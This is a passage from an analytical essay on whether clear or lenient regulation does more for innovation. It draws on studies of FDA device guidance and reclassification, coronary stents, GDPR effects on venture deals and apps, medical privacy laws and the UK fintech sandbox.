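The 6.1-month figure may overstate the benefit. By the time the FDA writes guidance, it has handled several applications, and reviewers might have become faster with practice anyway. The estimate also comes from only nine guidance documents. In addition, Stern measures approval time from the date a company submits its application. If a company reads the guidance and spends four extra months on tests that it would otherwise have done during the review, the approval time falls by 6.1 months but the device reaches hospitals only about two months sooner. However, a company that knows the criteria at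 the start can avoid running the wrong trial, a mistake Acorn apparently made, and measuring from submission leaves out that saving.

A cut of this size could decide whether a company develops a device at all. In the earlier example of a two-year approval process, guidance that saved $50,000 in legal fees but no time still left the firm with a loss of $25,600. If guidance also shortens the wait by 40%, to 1.2 years, the firm gains

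1,300,000 / 1.1^1.2 − 1,000,000 − 100,000 = about $59,500.

The firm now goes ahead and gains more than the $31,800 it would have gained if the agency had halved the wait but left its requirements vague.

### Who avoids going first

The first company to apply pays to find out what the FDA requires, and its competitors benefit from the precedent. A company with little money has more to gain from letting a competitor go first. This is another case where waiting has value, except that the company learns from a rival's experience instead of a government decision. Stern found that, among makers of heart devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among those that went first than among those that followed, depending on the definition of "constrained".

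This fits the claim that unclear rules hurt small firms most. But small firms might avoid going first even under perfectly clear rules, because developing an entirely new device is expensive and risky. Stern's data also covered only approved devices, so small firms that started new kinds of device but ran out of money before approval would look as though they had never tried.

Companies can also get guidance sooner by helping to write it. In Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern suggests that firms work with the FDA on evaluation standards very early in development. This could turn the burden of going first into an advantage, much as the GSM standard favoured Nokia and Ericsson. It could also let the first firm steer the standard towards tests that suit its own product.

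### Nanomedicine and the guidance that came four years later

Stern's evidence is about the speed of approval. In *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?*, Kwon, Youtie and colleagues (2022) asked whether a lack of guidance also slows invention. They studied nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles, for example to carry a drug to the right part of the body. In July 2007 an FDA task force published a report on such products, which they treat as an event that raised uncertainty.

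The 2007 report probably reduced uncertainty about the law but increased it about individual products. Uncertainty about products matters more to a company deciding whether to pay for a trial. The report concluded that the FDA's existing powers over products that need approval were comprehensive enough to cover nanomaterials, so Congress probably didn't need to pass a new law. But the same passage warned that nanoscale materials might change a product's "regulatory status/regulatory pathway", which meant a product might have to take a different route to market. The FDA promised more detailed guidance but didn't produce a draft until June 2011.

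Kwon and colleagues measured how often patents cited scientific papers, as a sign that someone was turning research into a product. They used difference-in-differences to compare 41,321 papers on drug delivery by nanoparticles with 2,705 papers on synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts, for which they found no similar regulatory event. Patent citations to the two groups followed similar trends before 2007. Afterward, citations to the nanoparticle papers fell relative to citations to the synthetic biology papers, but only for papers on emerging topics, where a company would have the least precedent.

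However, the timing fits the explanation poorly. Papers from 2008 and 2009 show no significant drop, although patents could cite them throughout the years without guidance. The drop begins with papers from 2010 or 2011, depending on how citations are counted, and persists in papers from 2012, which came out after the draft guidance. Research cuts made during the uncertain years could have had a delayed effect. Alternatively, synthetic biology may have become more useful to industry, which would make nanomedicine look worse by comparison. The number of nanomedicine patents did not fall after 2007, so any effect was on which discoveries companies used or how quickly they used them, not on whether they patented in the field.

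Kwon and colleagues also counted applications for premarket approval, the Class III route, that contained a word beginning with "nano". There were three in the year before the draft guidance and 15 in the year after, while the total number of applications hardly changed. Clinical trials take longer than a year, so most of the 15 products must have been well advanced when the draft appeared. That would fit the burst of shelved projects in Stokey's model. But the numbers are tiny, and companies learned from the draft that the FDA would consider whether a product contained nanoscale materials, so some may just have become more careful to mention them.

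Taken together, the nanomedicine results are suggestive at best. I would put much more weight on the approval times.

### Moving device types to a lighter class

The FDA can move a device type to a less strictly regulated class once experience has shown how risky it is. Rogers used these decisions to estimate the effect of regulatory strictness. The FDA moved twelve device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. A much larger group of low-risk products, such as ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I in the 1990s.

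Rogers used difference-in-differences to compare each affected device type with several sets of others. One set had similar numbers of patents and new products beforehand. Another treated similar ailments, so extended-wear contact lenses served as the comparison for daily-wear ones. A third consisted of types that the FDA moved only later. The affected types showed no sign of diverging from the others in the decade before the change. Firms would also have struggled to act early, because the decisions were hard to predict. The contact lens decision took nearly ten years, and for the low-risk group the FDA used an undisclosed cutoff based on past injuries.

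After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and new devices rose by 140% to 315%, from about eight patents and one new device per type each year. The new patents received two to three times as many citations as earlier ones. The number of companies submitting their first device rose by 600%, from about one per device type every ten years to seven.

New devices increased immediately, while patents rose gradually. Rogers suggests that companies had finished developing products that were not worth the cost of Class III approval, and that some were already selling them in Europe. The strict rule had delayed the use of those products but not their invention. The slower rise in patents points to new research that the strict rule had discouraged.

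The smaller step from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on invention. Patents rose by 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, and the prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. The price drop is the closest these results come to evidence of adoption, since lower prices should encourage use.

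The price estimate is less secure than the others because it depends on deciding which procedures use which devices. The 32% figure comes from an AI model's matching of procedures to 15 device types. When Rogers used a broader matching by professional medical coders, the estimated fall was about 13%. Prices did not change after moves from Class III to Class II, but Rogers could match only three of those twelve device types. Rogers (2023), an earlier draft of *Regulating the Innovators*, reported a 40% fall in prices after those moves, using claims from a single university hospital system. Because the later version did not find that fall, the 40% figure does not prove that lighter approval makes treatment cheaper.

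### What happened to safety

Patient safety appears to have improved when devices moved from Class II to Class I, which has lighter approval. Hospitalisations linked to the devices were 61% to 71% lower than Rogers would otherwise have expected, and deaths probably fell too.

The likely reason is that the companies became easier to sue. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave the makers of many Class II devices a defence in court, which they lost when their products moved to Class I. Large companies improved safety more than small ones, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy. In 2015, the FDA moved another group of devices whose makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not change. This supports Thierer's view that courts can partly replace regulators, provided the defendant can pay. The 1990s change was also less lenient than it looks, because these companies faced lighter regulation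 but a greater risk of being sued.

Moves from Class III to Class II had less reassuring results. Serious injuries did not change consistently, but the preferred comparison suggests a sizeable rise in hospitalisations. Results were worse for younger device types. Rogers estimates that these moves stop making injuries more severe only once a device type has been on the market for about 30 years. The exact age is very uncertain with so few cases, but the pattern is plausible because doctors and engineers need time to learn how a device fails.

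### Whether the lighter class was also clearer

Moving a device from Class III to Class II probably makes the approval requirements clearer as well as reducing the cost. A Class II applicant can compare its product with an existing one, and usually has a set of "special controls" to follow, which are best-practice requirements for that type of device. A Class III applicant may have to guess which trial will satisfy the FDA. Rogers does not measure the effect of clearer requirements separately from that of lower costs.

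One result is weak evidence that clarity mattered. New devices rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA approval, compared with about 50% among the most experienced. Experienced companies already knew what the agency wanted, so they had less to gain from a simpler process. Company size probably doesn't explain the difference, because size and experience were unrelated in Rogers's data. But inexperienced companies had submitted very few devices before, so even a few more would be a large percentage increase. They may also have faced longer delays in Class III, so a shorter process could have helped them more even if it was no clearer.

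Moving a device from Class II to Class I removes the company's uncertainty about whether the FDA will clear it, but creates uncertainty about how a jury would judge the product.

### What stricter testing taught buyers

Strict rules burden companies, but they can also benefit buyers, as Grennan and Town (2020) show in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. They studied coronary stents from 2004 to 2013, when the United States required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, while the European Union required only evidence of safety. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies checked the evidence.

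European doctors could choose from 39 different stents on average, compared with 11 in the United States, and stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier. But European doctors knew less about the stents available to them. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval. The trials of Europe-only stents were also much smaller, with an average of 280 patients compared with 1,313 for FDA-approved stents.

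Many stents went on sale in Europe while their American trials were still running, so Grennan and Town could study how European hospitals responded to the results. The stents in American trials were better on average from the start, but hospitals' use of both groups varied about equally when the stents first appeared. Over time, use of the stents in trials rose and became steadier, while use of the others did neither. Grennan and Town also estimate that hospitals learned practically nothing about quality from using stents in ordinary practice, since nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and how the patient fared.

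This counts against the argument that firms will voluntarily seek a certificate if buyers value it. Companies were free to run large trials for the European market, but most of those that sold only there don't seem to have done so. It also counts against the idea that society learns by letting people try things. Doctors implanted these stents in large numbers and still learned little, because learning from trial and error requires someone to keep track of the errors.

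Grennan and Town built a model to estimate how much testing would maximize the combined benefit to patients and companies. Requiring trials at least 16 to 17 months longer would have raised that benefit in Europe by 3% to 7%, while American policy was not statistically distinguishable from the best one. The model covers only one product, simplifies how companies decide whether to enter the market, and can't show what would happen if a government dropped safety testing. If doctors could learn as much from monitoring patients after approval as they do from trials, at no extra cost, the gain would be 15% to 18%, and regulators could let products in sooner.

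In 2017, Europe amended its device rules to require more evidence. Companies say that the delays discourage new products. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that, until two contributions in 2026, this claim rested largely on companies' own reports. One contribution is a mathematical model in which longer assessment uses up patent life. It estimates that three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and there is still little direct evidence of the stricter rules' effects.

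### Comparing guidance with reclassification

| Change | What mainly changed | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA publishes guidance | Clarity | Approval time | About 40% shorter |
| Class III to Class II | Strictness, probably clarity too | Patents and new devices | 140% to 315% more |
| Class II to Class I | Approval replaced by liability | Procedure prices | 13% to 32% lower |
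| American trial of a stent on sale in Europe | Knowledge of the product | Use in Europe | Higher and steadier |

The table can't show which change did more, because it measures one by waiting time, which fell 40%, and the other by patents, which rose 140%. Converting both into money gives a rough comparison. If a delay of 7.2 months costs 7% of what a company spends to bring a device to market, cutting 6.1 months is worth about 6%, or $6 million for a device that costs $100 million to bring to market. The Class II route costs $51 million less on average than the Class III route, a saving more than eight times as large.

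The comparison overstates the benefit of reclassification, because Class II devices tend to be simpler and would cost less to test in any class. It also leaves out the repeat trials that guidance helps companies avoid. Even if the true ratio is only three or four to one, lighter approval changed company budgets more than guidance did, and it would be surprising if guidance alone had tripled the number of new devices. On this evidence, leniency has a larger effect than clearer guidance on how many devices companies invent and sell.

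Guidance has very little downside for patients because it doesn't require the FDA to give up any evidence about safety. The agency can also publish it while a technology is still new. Reclassification seems safest for device types that have been around for decades, but new products of those types are the least likely to change medicine. For a new technology, better guidance may be the only one of the two available.

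### When the clear answer is a strict one

The FDA's guidance showed companies how to get a product approved, but clarifying the law can also confirm that it is as strict as companies had feared. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited crops, whose DNA has been changed at a chosen point, fall under the EU's law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Breeders had hoped that edited plants with no genes from another species would be exempt, as plants from older methods of inducing mutations were. After the ruling they knew that they would need a risk assessment and an authorisation before selling such a crop.

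As in the earlier investment example, a breeder who had been waiting for the decision might drop the project once it was made. A fall in European research after 2018 would therefore contradict the claim that firms can plan around any rule as long as they know what it is, but it would not show that clarity is harmful.

Experience with older GM crops suggests why breeders would expect the worst. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* describes research by Smyth, McDonald and Falck-Zepeda, who found that businesses suspend investment when regulatory decisions take longer than six years. They concluded that regulators who decide consistently, promptly and on scientific grounds don't create undue uncertainty, whereas the EU's precautionary system had discouraged investment in GM crops. A shorter process seems tolerable. The article also describes a study of new food products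 by Brookes and Downes, who found that an approval process of 12 to 18 months left companies with an average return of 21.3%, within the 15% to 25% they typically aim for.

Smyth and colleagues blame uncertainty, but a six-year wait might deter a company from investing even if it knew in advance how long approval would take. The ruling was also less clear than it first appears, because it settled which law applied to edited crops but not how long authorisation would take or whether European governments would ever grant it. That left breeders with most of their doubts about the outcome, nearly the reverse of what the FDA's guidance did for stents.

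The ruling did not settle the matter for good. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a law for "new genomic techniques", the EU's term for gene editing and similar methods. The law would exempt edited plants from most GMO requirements if they could also have arisen through conventional breeding, while other edited plants would remain subject to them. A breeder who closed a research programme in 2018 because the law was clear and strict would have read it correctly but been wrong to assume it would stay that way.

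## Data protection law and investment

If firms can plan around any rule they know, even a strict one, investment should not fall once the text of a law is final. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a test, because companies and investors could read its final text from April 2016, two years before it began to apply in May 2018.

The GDPR covers any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever it is based. The organisation must have a legal basis for each use of the data, such as the person's consent. It must also state the purpose in advance, collect no more than it needs and keep records that prove it has done so. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

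The text of the GDPR was settled in 2016, but what it required of firms was still unclear. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026) points out that the law sets out principles and leaves each firm to work out what they mean for its own products. In Kaplow's terms, much of the law is a standard.

### Venture deals before and after May 2018

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, used difference-in-differences to compare venture funding in the EU with funding in the United States and the rest of the world. Funding for EU ventures fell relative to funding elsewhere, mainly after May 2018. The effects between April 2016 and May 2018 were "considerably lesser".

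INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reports in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) that EU ventures closed 26.1% fewer deals a month over roughly the first year of enforcement than the comparison with American ventures implied. The fall was about 31% for ventures that depend heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. Deals for ventures that sell to consumers had already fallen significantly after April 2016, while deals for ventures that sell to other businesses fell only once the law applied.

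These falls are relative to other countries. Martin and von Grafenstein note that venture capital investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so the GDPR may have slowed its growth without reversing it.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, extended the data to the end of 2019 and compared deals led by American and European investors. After May 2018, deals in EU ventures fell by 20.6% when the lead investor was American and by 13% when the lead investor was European, though the second figure was only weakly significant. They estimated the lost American investment at more than $1.58 billion a year.

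In this comparison, anything else that favoured American ventures from 2018 would look like an effect of the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein raise this problem with a study of cloud computing, which found that by 2020 European firms stored 26% less data than American firms, relative to earlier trends. Investment in AI more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 but stagnated in Europe, which could explain much of that gap. The same boom could have widened the gap in venture deals, especially since Jia and colleagues count ventures tagged "AI" as data-related. However, the earlier study found a similar fall when it compared the EU with countries other than the United States.

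The figures for ventures that don't depend much on data allow a more cautious estimate. Their American-led deals also fell, by about 15%, compared with 25% for data-related ventures. If something other than the GDPR caused the whole of the smaller fall, the GDPR's own effect on data-related ventures would be

1 − 0.75 / 0.85 = 12%.

This estimate is probably too low, since almost every company handles some personal data, though it could be too high if the AI boom drew American money away from data-related ventures in Europe. Still, it suggests that the headline figure of 26% may considerably overstate the law's effect.

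### What the timing implies

Venture investors usually hold a stake for years, so a burden they understood should have put them off before the GDPR began to apply. This counts against the most obvious reading of the timing, that a strict rule does harm when it starts to apply. Suppose a company will earn the same profit in each of the seven years after an investment, and the GDPR will reduce that profit by a tenth in every year it applies. An investor who buys in May 2018 loses that tenth for seven years, and one who buys in May 2017 loses it for six. Ignoring discounting, six-sevenths (86%) of the law's effect on the value of a deal should therefore have appeared a year early.

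Different obstacles to investment would have left different patterns:

| Main obstacle | April 2016: text final | May 2018: law applies | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about what the text would say | Deals rise | Little change | Little change |
| A burden investors understood | Deals fall | Small further fall | Fall lasts |
| A burden investors noticed late | Little change | Deals fall | Fall lasts |
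| Doubt about enforcement | Little change or a fall | Deals fall | Deals recover |
| **Observed** | Little change overall, but fewer consumer deals | Deals fall | Partial recovery by the end of 2019 |

EU institutions were still negotiating the text of the GDPR for most of the period from January 2014 to April 2016. If regulatory certainty encourages investment, completing the text should have released some delayed investment. Jia and colleagues estimate that, relative to comparable American deals, European deals were 8% to 9% higher between April 2016, when the regulation was adopted, and May 2018, when it took effect, than in the earlier period. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

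Investors may well have noticed the burden of the GDPR late. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google searches for "GDPR" rose only slightly from 2016 and then jumped in the quarter when the law took effect. Part of the burden also could not be known from reading the law. Many young companies rely on Google, Facebook, Amazon or Apple to reach customers or sell advertising. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), an earlier draft of the 2021 study, reports that these platforms began to reveal their own tighter rules on data only in the month before the law took effect.

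Doubt about enforcement also fits the timing, and Bernanke's theory of waiting explains why it might matter more in 2018 than in 2016. In April 2016, an investor would have had to wait more than two years to see how regulators would use their powers. By the summer of 2018, a few months might have been enough to learn something, so waiting became more attractive. The theory also implies that deals should recover as regulators act. Jia and colleagues found that the fall in deals involving American investors reached 26% in the first ten months and eased to about 15% by the end of 2019.

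The split between the 15% and the rest doesn't separate the effect of strictness from the effect of uncertainty. The 15% could include some uncertainty, since investors could still have been unsure about enforcement at the end of 2019, and the rest could include the one-off cost of setting up new systems, which would also fade.

Websites show more clearly how firms reacted to a deadline and then relaxed. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a count of third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies track visitors, on European news sites. The sites placed about 87 on a European visitor's device just before 25 May 2018 and about 32 just after, and the number later rose to about 58. The law's text hadn't changed since 2016, so the sites' owners must have been responding to something else. Martin and von Grafenstein think online tracking recovered because firms adopted tools for collecting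 consent and because regulators tolerated practices of uncertain legality. If so, the law was more lenient in practice than many firms had feared.

### Foreign investors and national regulators

In a separate summary of their findings, Jia, Jin and Wagman report that deals fell by 12.1% for investors in the venture's own country, 15.8% for investors elsewhere in the EU and 22.2% for foreign investors. They suggest that local investors knew more about how strictly the local regulator would enforce the law. Compliance costs alone should have made all three groups pull back by similar amounts, because a venture's compliance costs don't depend on who owns its shares.

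The 2025 study also supports this. American-led deals fell by about 16% in European ventures where the investor had already led a funding round, compared with 23% in ventures that had never raised money before the GDPR. American investors also became more likely to invest alongside European investors, who could help with local rules. This is the best evidence that uncertainty, and not only cost, reduced investment. It isn't conclusive, because an American investor who turns down a Berlin start-up can easily find another in Boston, while a German investor may have fewer alternatives.

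Investors had good reason to care about location, because national authorities enforce the GDPR and a company's main regulator depends on where it has its main office. Martin and von Grafenstein found signs of large differences between countries in medical research. A major German university hospital shared very little data, despite political pressure, because compliance was complex. Dutch and Austrian practice seemed to support sharing. According to an Italian account, strict local readings of the law blocked most observational studies. In Finland, a separate national law in 2020 hurt research using medical registries, but the GDPR did not.

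Differences in how national regulators interpret the GDPR can involve both strictness and uncertainty. A harsh reading of the law is a strict rule for an Italian hospital that knows its regulator well, but it creates uncertainty for an American investor choosing between Milan and Amsterdam. Separating the two effects would require comparing countries whose regulators are equally strict but publish different amounts of guidance. Martin and von Grafenstein found that no research had systematically tested which mechanism was most responsible for the GDPR's effects on innovation.

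### What firms report

Firms complain about both legal uncertainty and strict rules. In surveys by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, about 80% of companies called legal uncertainty a key challenge, and almost as many had not fully implemented the GDPR six years after it took effect. About 80% also said that the law had made their business processes more complicated, which is a complaint about strictness. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge, 48% extra costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the law's details.

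The Bitkom results also suggest that a decision doesn't end this uncertainty. In 2019, 14% of companies said that the GDPR had caused innovation projects to fail or never start in the previous year. In every survey since 2020, the share has been at least 56%.

Firms have little reason to wait when a law stays vague, but Calfee and Craswell's theory implies that the vagueness can lead them to over-comply when penalties are as large as the GDPR's. Martin and von Grafenstein mention economists at a European public institution who had to limit their automatic collection of prices from websites, and accept worse data, in case they also picked up personal data from public product reviews. The GDPR provides ways to reduce such doubts, including codes of conduct and certification, but data protection authorities made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone has used them.

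Martin and von Grafenstein agree that the GDPR has harmed innovation, but they disagree about the remedy along much the same lines as the two camps in the wider dispute. Martin, a political scientist, wants lawmakers to reduce the law's requirements. He argues that firms need more freedom to use data and that easier compliance alone will achieve little. Von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks the text already allows much of what firms want. For example, it presumes that research, including private research, is compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. On that view, firms hold back because they are unsure of their rights.

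Von Grafenstein's argument is plausible for research, where the GDPR has generous exemptions that many organisations seem afraid to use. It is weaker for a start-up whose business depends on buying data about strangers, because a clearer GDPR would mostly confirm that the start-up lacks the legal basis it needs.

### Apps that left the market

Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

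They expected the number of new apps to start falling before departures rose. Someone deciding whether to develop an app has to think about future profits, so a law can discourage new apps as soon as it is announced. The owner of an existing app has already paid to develop it and has no reason to withdraw it until the law applies. The raw counts fit this theory, since the number of new apps began to fall before May 2018 and departures peaked when the law took effect that month. In their statistical estimates, though, the number of new apps stayed roughly level until then.

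The figure for departures is doubtful because the study has no control group. The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever a developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues couldn't find developers it didn't affect. In the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six distant countries, including India and Japan. Either the GDPR affected Indian developers almost as much as European ones, or apps were disappearing everywhere for another reason.

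In a 2022 reply to Janßen and colleagues, Kollnig and Binns argue that apps were disappearing from Google's store because Google was removing them. The company had begun to clear out old, copied and non-compliant apps, and its store lost more than 116,000 in a single day more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no similar drop in its total. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies as a cause but thought the timing ruled them out. They also noted that apps requesting sensitive information were about twice as likely as others to leave within a quarter. But Google was targeting apps that collected such information without a privacy policy, so either its removals or the GDPR could explain that pattern.

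The fall in new apps is more convincing, because it also happened in Apple's store, where the number of new apps had halved by late 2018. Google's clean-up can't explain that, but a maturing market might, so the fall doesn't prove that the GDPR was responsible. The developers' survey suggests a smaller effect. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. One developer reported removing several small apps, partly because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation".

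The apps that left around May 2018 had only about 3.3% of total use, but the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of new apps will probably also prevent many successes. This supports Thierer's argument for trial and error.

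### From new products to improved ones

Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, found that firms affected by data protection rules shifted from radical to incremental innovation, with no significant change in how much they developed overall. They used the German innovation survey from 2011 to 2020 to compare firms that said the rules had affected their innovation with similar firms that said the rules had not. Among the affected firms, the share of sales from incremental innovations, such as products new to the firm but not to the market, rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from radical innovations, products that nobody had sold before, fell by 0.9 points. These changes came mainly from small and young firms.

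This study measures sales, so it comes closer to measuring adoption than a count of patents or deals does. Blind and colleagues think the GDPR forced firms to put their data in order, which helped them improve existing products but left fewer resources for new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein interpret the results less favorably, suggesting that firms may have changed their products just to comply and reported the altered versions as innovations. Even firms that said the GDPR had hampered them sold more incremental innovations, so they apparently didn't value these innovations very highly.

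The comparison also depends on managers' judgment of whether the GDPR affected them. A manager whose new product has failed may be more likely to blame the law, which would make the affected group look worse at radical innovation than it was.

Some evidence suggests that compliance can prepare a firm for new technology. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of large American financial companies in which those with more European business later invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had made them organise their data. But the study covered only 11 companies, all rich and free to use looser American rules at home. Among German firms in the information sector, the share that said the GDPR had hindered or prevented their use of AI rose from 13% in 2020 to 24% in 2024.

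The shift towards safer products is a little surprising given the OECD's environmental research, which found that flexible rules encouraged invention. The GDPR is flexible too, since it rarely tells a firm which technology to use. The difference may be that a factory under a pollution charge can measure its emissions and calculate what it owes, whereas a firm under the GDPR finds out only afterwards whether its chosen method was good enough, which makes the flexibility less useful.

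### Whether privacy law builds trust

Strict testing helped persuade buyers to choose stents, and a strict privacy law might similarly make people more willing to use a technology. Medical records are a good way to test this because patients care about keeping them private and American states have passed different privacy laws.

Miller and Tucker (2009), in *Privacy protection and technology diffusion*, studied hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records. Privacy law could encourage adoption by reassuring patients, or discourage it by making records harder to exchange. They found that the second effect was larger. INFORMS put the overall reduction at 24% (*State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%*).

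How adoption spread between hospitals helps explain the result. The University of Virginia, where Miller worked, reports that in states without hospital privacy laws, one hospital's adoption made a neighbouring hospital 7% more likely to adopt, since each gained a partner to exchange records with. The effect disappeared in states with such laws. Tucker also told Computerwoche, in *Privacy rules slow adoption of electronic medical records*, that hospitals might have to pay for special filters and access controls to comply with state law.

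States that pass privacy laws may differ from others in ways that also affect hospitals. In a 2007 working paper, Miller and Tucker therefore used the number of people who had signed up for the "Do Not Call" list, which blocks telemarketing, to predict which states would have privacy laws, and got similar results. Deven McGraw, a privacy advocate, objected that the study relied on old data.

Adjerid and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, reached a more favourable conclusion about privacy regulation. They studied health information exchanges, which let separate hospitals and doctors share patients' records. Among states that offered incentives to set up exchanges, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in the number of working exchanges. Exchanges in those states also reported less concern about privacy.

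The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Adjerid and colleagues found that privacy rules without incentives could reduce the number of exchanges, which is close to what Miller and Tucker found for medical records. A consent rule adds work, because someone must ask each patient and record the answer. Incentives may pay for that work, while the rule still reassures patients. If so, strict rules can help a technology spread when someone funds compliance. Alternatively, states that passed both kinds of law may have been more determined to make exchanges work. The study by Adjerid and colleagues also counted exchanges, so a state with several small ones could score higher than a state with one that everybody used.

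Miller and Tucker later studied genetic testing and found that testing rose or fell depending on the type of privacy rule. As Jia, Jin and Wagman describe the research in their 2018 draft, people's decisions to take a test were related to how they were informed and how much control they had over their information. Informing patients and giving them control could easily have opposite effects on testing. A long form describing everything that might happen to the data could frighten a patient who had never thought about it, while a patient with a right to stop the clinic passing on the result does not have to do anything at the time of the test.

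There is little evidence that the GDPR has increased adoption through trust. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical paper on whether the law had raised trust, and it concluded that the law had not. They add that people routinely use the products of companies they say they distrust.

In one encouraging example, a well-known company had to ask its existing customers for consent again. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, and sales went up. But only 4.7% agreed to let the company track their location, and only 3.5% to let it share their data with other firms. Customers seem willing to trust a company they already know when the law gives them control. This trust does little to help a new company, which has no existing customers and may depend on data from other firms.

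## Fintech sandboxes, crowdfunding and crypto rules

Investors and customers who know nothing about a new company may trust it more if a regulator has vetted it. A regulatory sandbox offers such vetting. Selected firms test products on real customers under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, announced the first sandbox in 2015. More than 50 countries have since copied it, and some governments now run sandboxes for AI.

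A firm in a sandbox gets advice about the law, some relief from the usual rules during the test, and a regulator's stamp of approval. The advice makes the rules clearer, and the relief makes them more lenient. The stamp of approval gives investors information about the firm without clarifying or loosening the rules. A successful sandbox is therefore evidence for clear rules or for lenient ones only if we know which of these benefits helped.

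### How the UK sandbox works

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the scheme worked in its first years. The FCA admitted firms in cohorts of about 25, with two six-month test periods a year. An applicant had to offer a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers and show that it needed the FCA's help. It also needed a well-developed test plan and a way to compensate customers if something went wrong.

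Each successful firm got a case officer, who helped it design the test, pointed out which rules applied and guided it through the authorisation paperwork. The firm then sold its product to a limited number of customers under a restricted authorisation and reported regularly to the FCA. After six months it submitted a final report and left. Many firms then applied for permanent authorisation.

The relief was modest and short. A firm in the sandbox still needed authorisation, and once it left, it faced the same rules as its competitors. An investor who expects to hold a stake for years has little reason to pay more for six months of lighter rules.

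Large companies took part too. *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (McKee and Troullinou, 2022) lists Barclays, NatWest and the London Stock Exchange Group among the participants, along with the Post Office, which tested a digital identity app. These organisations can afford lawyers, so they presumably wanted more than basic legal advice.

### Money raised after entering

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) report in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox and were 50% more likely to raise any capital. The firms also became more likely to survive and to patent.

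According to the earlier version of the study, the researchers estimated the effect on funding by following 56 start-ups, which entered the sandbox in five cohorts, from 2014 to mid-2019. They could compare a firm that entered in November 2016, for example, with one that would enter in July 2018. Because the FCA eventually accepted both, this comparison removes much of the difference between firms that the FCA chooses and firms that it doesn't. A second comparison, between 54 sandbox firms and 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same result.

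The rise of 50% is smaller than it sounds. As the researchers explain in a summary for VoxEU, a firm's chance of raising capital in a given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2%. Over two years, that adds up to

8 × (9.2% − 6.1%) = 25%,

so about one firm in four raised money one extra time.

The figure of 15%, which Cornelli and colleagues put at $700,000 for an average deal, is less precise than it looks. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, so they took the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. Estimates made this way can change if the amounts are in dollars instead of millions of dollars. The increase itself is more certain than its size, because other statistical methods designed for data with many zeros also showed an increase.

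Comparing early cohorts with later ones also can't fully account for when firms apply. A start-up that is ready to test its product on customers is probably also ready to raise money. Of two equally good firms, the one that applies first may simply be closer to its launch. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms had not been raising unusual amounts before they entered, and that the cohorts were similar in most recorded respects. However, a firm about to launch might have looked much like the others until it entered.

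The effect on survival is relative to other firms. Shortly before the seventh cohort began, more than one-fifth of the fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox had still collapsed, according to eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed*.

### Advice, relief or a stamp of approval

Cornelli and colleagues considered three explanations for the extra funding. The sandbox might give a firm publicity, certify its quality, or reduce the cost and uncertainty of dealing with the law.

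Several results fit the certification explanation. Funding rose mainly for firms less than five years old, and did not rise for firms affiliated with large listed companies. The effect was about twice as large for venture capital deals as for other deals. The number of new investors in each deal rose by 30%, and a larger share of them were American. Young firms are hard to judge, especially for investors who are new to them or live abroad, so a regulator's approval should be most useful in these cases.

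The timing also suggests that investors responded mainly to a firm's admission to the sandbox, rather than gradually learning that the firm was good. Funding rose most in the first two quarters after entry. When the researchers left out the first year, the remaining effect was small and no longer statistically significant.

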